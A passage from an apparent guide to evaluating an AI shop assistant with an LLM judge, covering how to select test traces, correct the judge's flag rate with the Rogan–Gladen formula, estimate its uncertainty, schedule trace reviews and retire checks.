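The team needs both rates because a useless judge can still have high overall accuracy. If 8% of sessions contain a repeated question, a judge that passes everything is 92% accurate. Real judges can come close to this. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study from AICET at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 language models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They passed more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

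### Which traces to keep out of the final test

Husain and Shankar suggest reusing labelled traces from error analysis to test the judge. This saves work, but it can make the judge look better than it is. The person who defined the failure mode wrote the definition to fit those traces, including the difficult ones, so a judge using that definition will classify them more easily than new traces.

Suppose 20 of the 40 failing test traces had shaped the definition. The judge flags all 20 of those and 16 of the other 20. Its measured true positive rate is 36 out of 40, or 90%, but its rate on new failures is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The shop would expect the judge to miss one failure in ten when it actually misses one in five.

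The nine traces that revealed this failure mode can go into the prompt examples or the development set. The manager should finish the definition before labelling the final test traces. If a test trace leads to a new rule, the team should move it to the development set and replace it in the test set.

The way the team finds failing traces affects how accurate the judge appears. At a rate of about 8%, the team would have to read roughly 480 random sessions to find 40 with a repeated question. A model could find candidates much faster, but it would tend to find obvious cases, and a judge based on a similar model would then catch nearly all of them. If 480 sessions are too many to read, the team can combine several unrelated search methods and record which one found each trace. If the judge catches 95% of the traces that a model found but only 70% of those from customer complaints, the combined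 figure is too high.

### Correcting the judge's count

On the final test, the shop's judge flags 36 of the 40 failing traces, a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.90, and passes 38 of the 40 passing ones, a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.95. The team then runs it on 1,000 new sessions, and it flags 120, or 12%.

As with the Inspect Scout scanners, the raw count includes false alarms and leaves out missed failures. Let θ be the true share of sessions with the failure and p the share that the judge flags. The flags consist of the real failures it catches and the good sessions it flags by mistake:

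p = TPR × θ + (1 − TNR) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (TPR + TNR − 1) × θ + (1 − TNR), and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in the same way. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

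At 8.2%, about 82 of the 1,000 sessions contain a repeated question. The judge catches about 74 of them and wrongly flags about 46 of the other 918, so about 62% of its flags are right. The formula corrects only the total, so somebody still has to read the 120 flagged sessions to learn which flags are right. If the failure affected only 1% of sessions, about 15% of the same judge's flags would be right.

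This judge's raw count overstates any failure that affects less than a third of sessions, because false alarms then outnumber misses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the correction in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates. Their 95% interval for the corrected rate contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few of the 21 rates. The Python library *judgy*, available on PyPI, also does the calculation, but it reports the success rate, so a team has to subtract the result from 1 to get the failure rate.

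### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The shop measured its judge on only 80 traces. With n fresh sessions, m₁ failing test traces and m₀ passing ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√( p(1 − p)/n + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ ) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues use, the shop's 95% interval runs from 0% to about 15%. Running the judge on all 4,000 sessions would hardly narrow it, because roughly nine tenths of the variance comes from the last term under the root, which depends on the 40 passing traces. The judge passed 38 of them, but its true negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%. If it were 88%, false alarms could account for the whole 12%, and there might be no repeated questions.

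Labeling more passing traces, which are easy to find, would narrow the interval. If the judge passed 190 of 200 such traces, the interval would be about 4% to 12%. Equal numbers of passes and failures are useful for developing a judge but inefficient for estimating how often a rare failure occurs. For the shop's figures, Lee and colleagues' allocation rule gives between five and six passing traces for each failing one.

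A team that wants the failure rate only once may not need a judge. If the manager labelled 80 random sessions and found seven with the failure, the interval would be about 4% to 17%, which is no wider than the judge's and, unlike the judge's, excludes zero. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tried gave a corrected estimate with lower variance than the same number of human labels used directly. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, a judge did better than the human labels. The shop's judge is worth having mainly because the team can run it again after every change and use it to find examples.

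### When the correction misleads

The formula divides by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.85 for the shop's judge and zero for one that guesses at random. For judges like those in the Singapore study, the divisor would be about 0.2, so dividing by it would make any error in the numerator about five times as large. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the shop's judge flagged 4% of sessions, the corrected rate would be −1.2%, which the team would report as zero.

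The test traces may contain a different share of failures from live traffic, as the shop's half-and-half set does, but the formula requires the judge to make mistakes at the same rates in both. Suppose that in December many customers buy gifts and ask about several orders at once. The agent correctly asks which order they mean, and the judge mistakes some of these questions for repeats, so its true negative rate drops to 0.90. The true failure rate is still 8.2%, but the judge now flags 16.6% of sessions. With the old rates, the formula gives 13.6%, and the team would think the agent had become much worse.

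A change to the agent can have the same effect. A new version might write "Just to check, is this about order 7316?", a kind of message that has rarely appeared in the judge's inputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates can make a comparison worse. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. One judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but was better on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval far from zero.

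The shop should label some sessions from the new version before it claims an improvement. Fiedler had better results with another method, PPI++. It takes the failure rate in a hand-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates in that sample and in the fresh sessions. In the biology comparison, PPI++ at least identified the better model, though it overstated the difference. Lee and colleagues prefer the older Rogan–Gladen formula because methods like PPI++ become biased when the labelled sample and the live traffic have different failure rates. The shop's balanced test set would cause this problem. A team should consider PPI++ if it can label a random sample from each version, but it needs the Rogan–Gladen formula if its labelled set is deliberately balanced.

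In either case, Fiedler recommends reporting both of the judge's rates with their intervals and making a weaker claim when they are poor. Choosing whichever method gives the most favourable number does not solve the problem.

### When to read again

The team runs the test set before each release, mostly with code checks, to catch known failures. It runs the judge on a sample of live sessions to estimate how often a failure still happens. *AI Evals* suggests investigating when the lower end of the interval crosses a threshold the team has chosen. An interval as wide as 0% to 15% would delay that investigation, which is another reason to label more passing traces. In the meantime, a sudden rise in the raw flag rate is reason enough to read some of the flagged sessions.

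Test sets and judges can't find a failure mode that nobody has described, so people have to keep reading traces. hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) recommends at least 100 fresh traces in each full review, with reviews typically every two to four weeks. Between reviews, it suggests reading 10 to 20 traces a week, mainly unusual ones. A new product needs a full analysis every week until its failure patterns settle, while a mature one may need it only monthly. New features, prompt changes, a different model, major bug fixes, incidents and surges in complaints call for an extra review.

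For the shop, a monthly review and 15 traces a week come to about 160 traces a month, or 4% of its sessions. These numbers are rules of thumb from consulting. If three reviews in a row don't change the list of failure modes, the team could reasonably wait longer before the next one. The weekly traces don't replace the random part of the monthly batch.

The judge needs its own review. Husain and Shankar's course reader, which a student quotes in *Discord Channel Fetcher with Thread Support*, recommends labelling a handful of new traces regularly, perhaps every week, and recalculating the judge's error rates. Ten random sessions a week would soon reveal a rise in false alarms, but they would contain fewer than one repeated question on average, so collecting 40 of these failures would take most of a year. The team can add failures it finds in other ways, such as through complaints, but not those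 it finds through the judge's own flags.

### When to retire a check

A check that always passes gives no new information. *AI Evals* recommends running it less often or retiring it, starting with expensive judges, but suggests trying to make the cases harder first. Anthropic turns difficult cases that an agent has learned to pass reliably into regression tests, which should pass nearly every time and warn the team if something breaks.

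Whether to keep or retire a check depends mostly on what it costs to run and how much harm the failure would cause. The shop can keep its order-status check indefinitely because it costs almost nothing to run and a false cancellation is expensive for the customer. An expensive judge for a minor formatting preference should be retired early. *AI Evals* recommends keeping even a costly judge that never finds anything if it guards against a serious failure, such as a legal assistant disclosing confidential information, and running it before each release.

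The repeated-question judge has a true negative rate of 0.95, so it will flag about 50 of every 1,000 sessions even if the agent never asks for the same information twice. The team can consider retiring the judge when the flag rate has stayed near 5% for a few months and people who read the flagged sessions find only false alarms. The team should also read some of the sessions that the judge passes, since a judge that had stopped recognising the failure would produce the same low rate. The test cases for repeated questions can stay in the set and run before major changes.

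Adding and retiring cases means this year's pass rate isn't comparable with last year's. *AI Evals* recommends also using product measures to follow long-term progress. The shop could track the share of customers who contact it again about the same order within a week.
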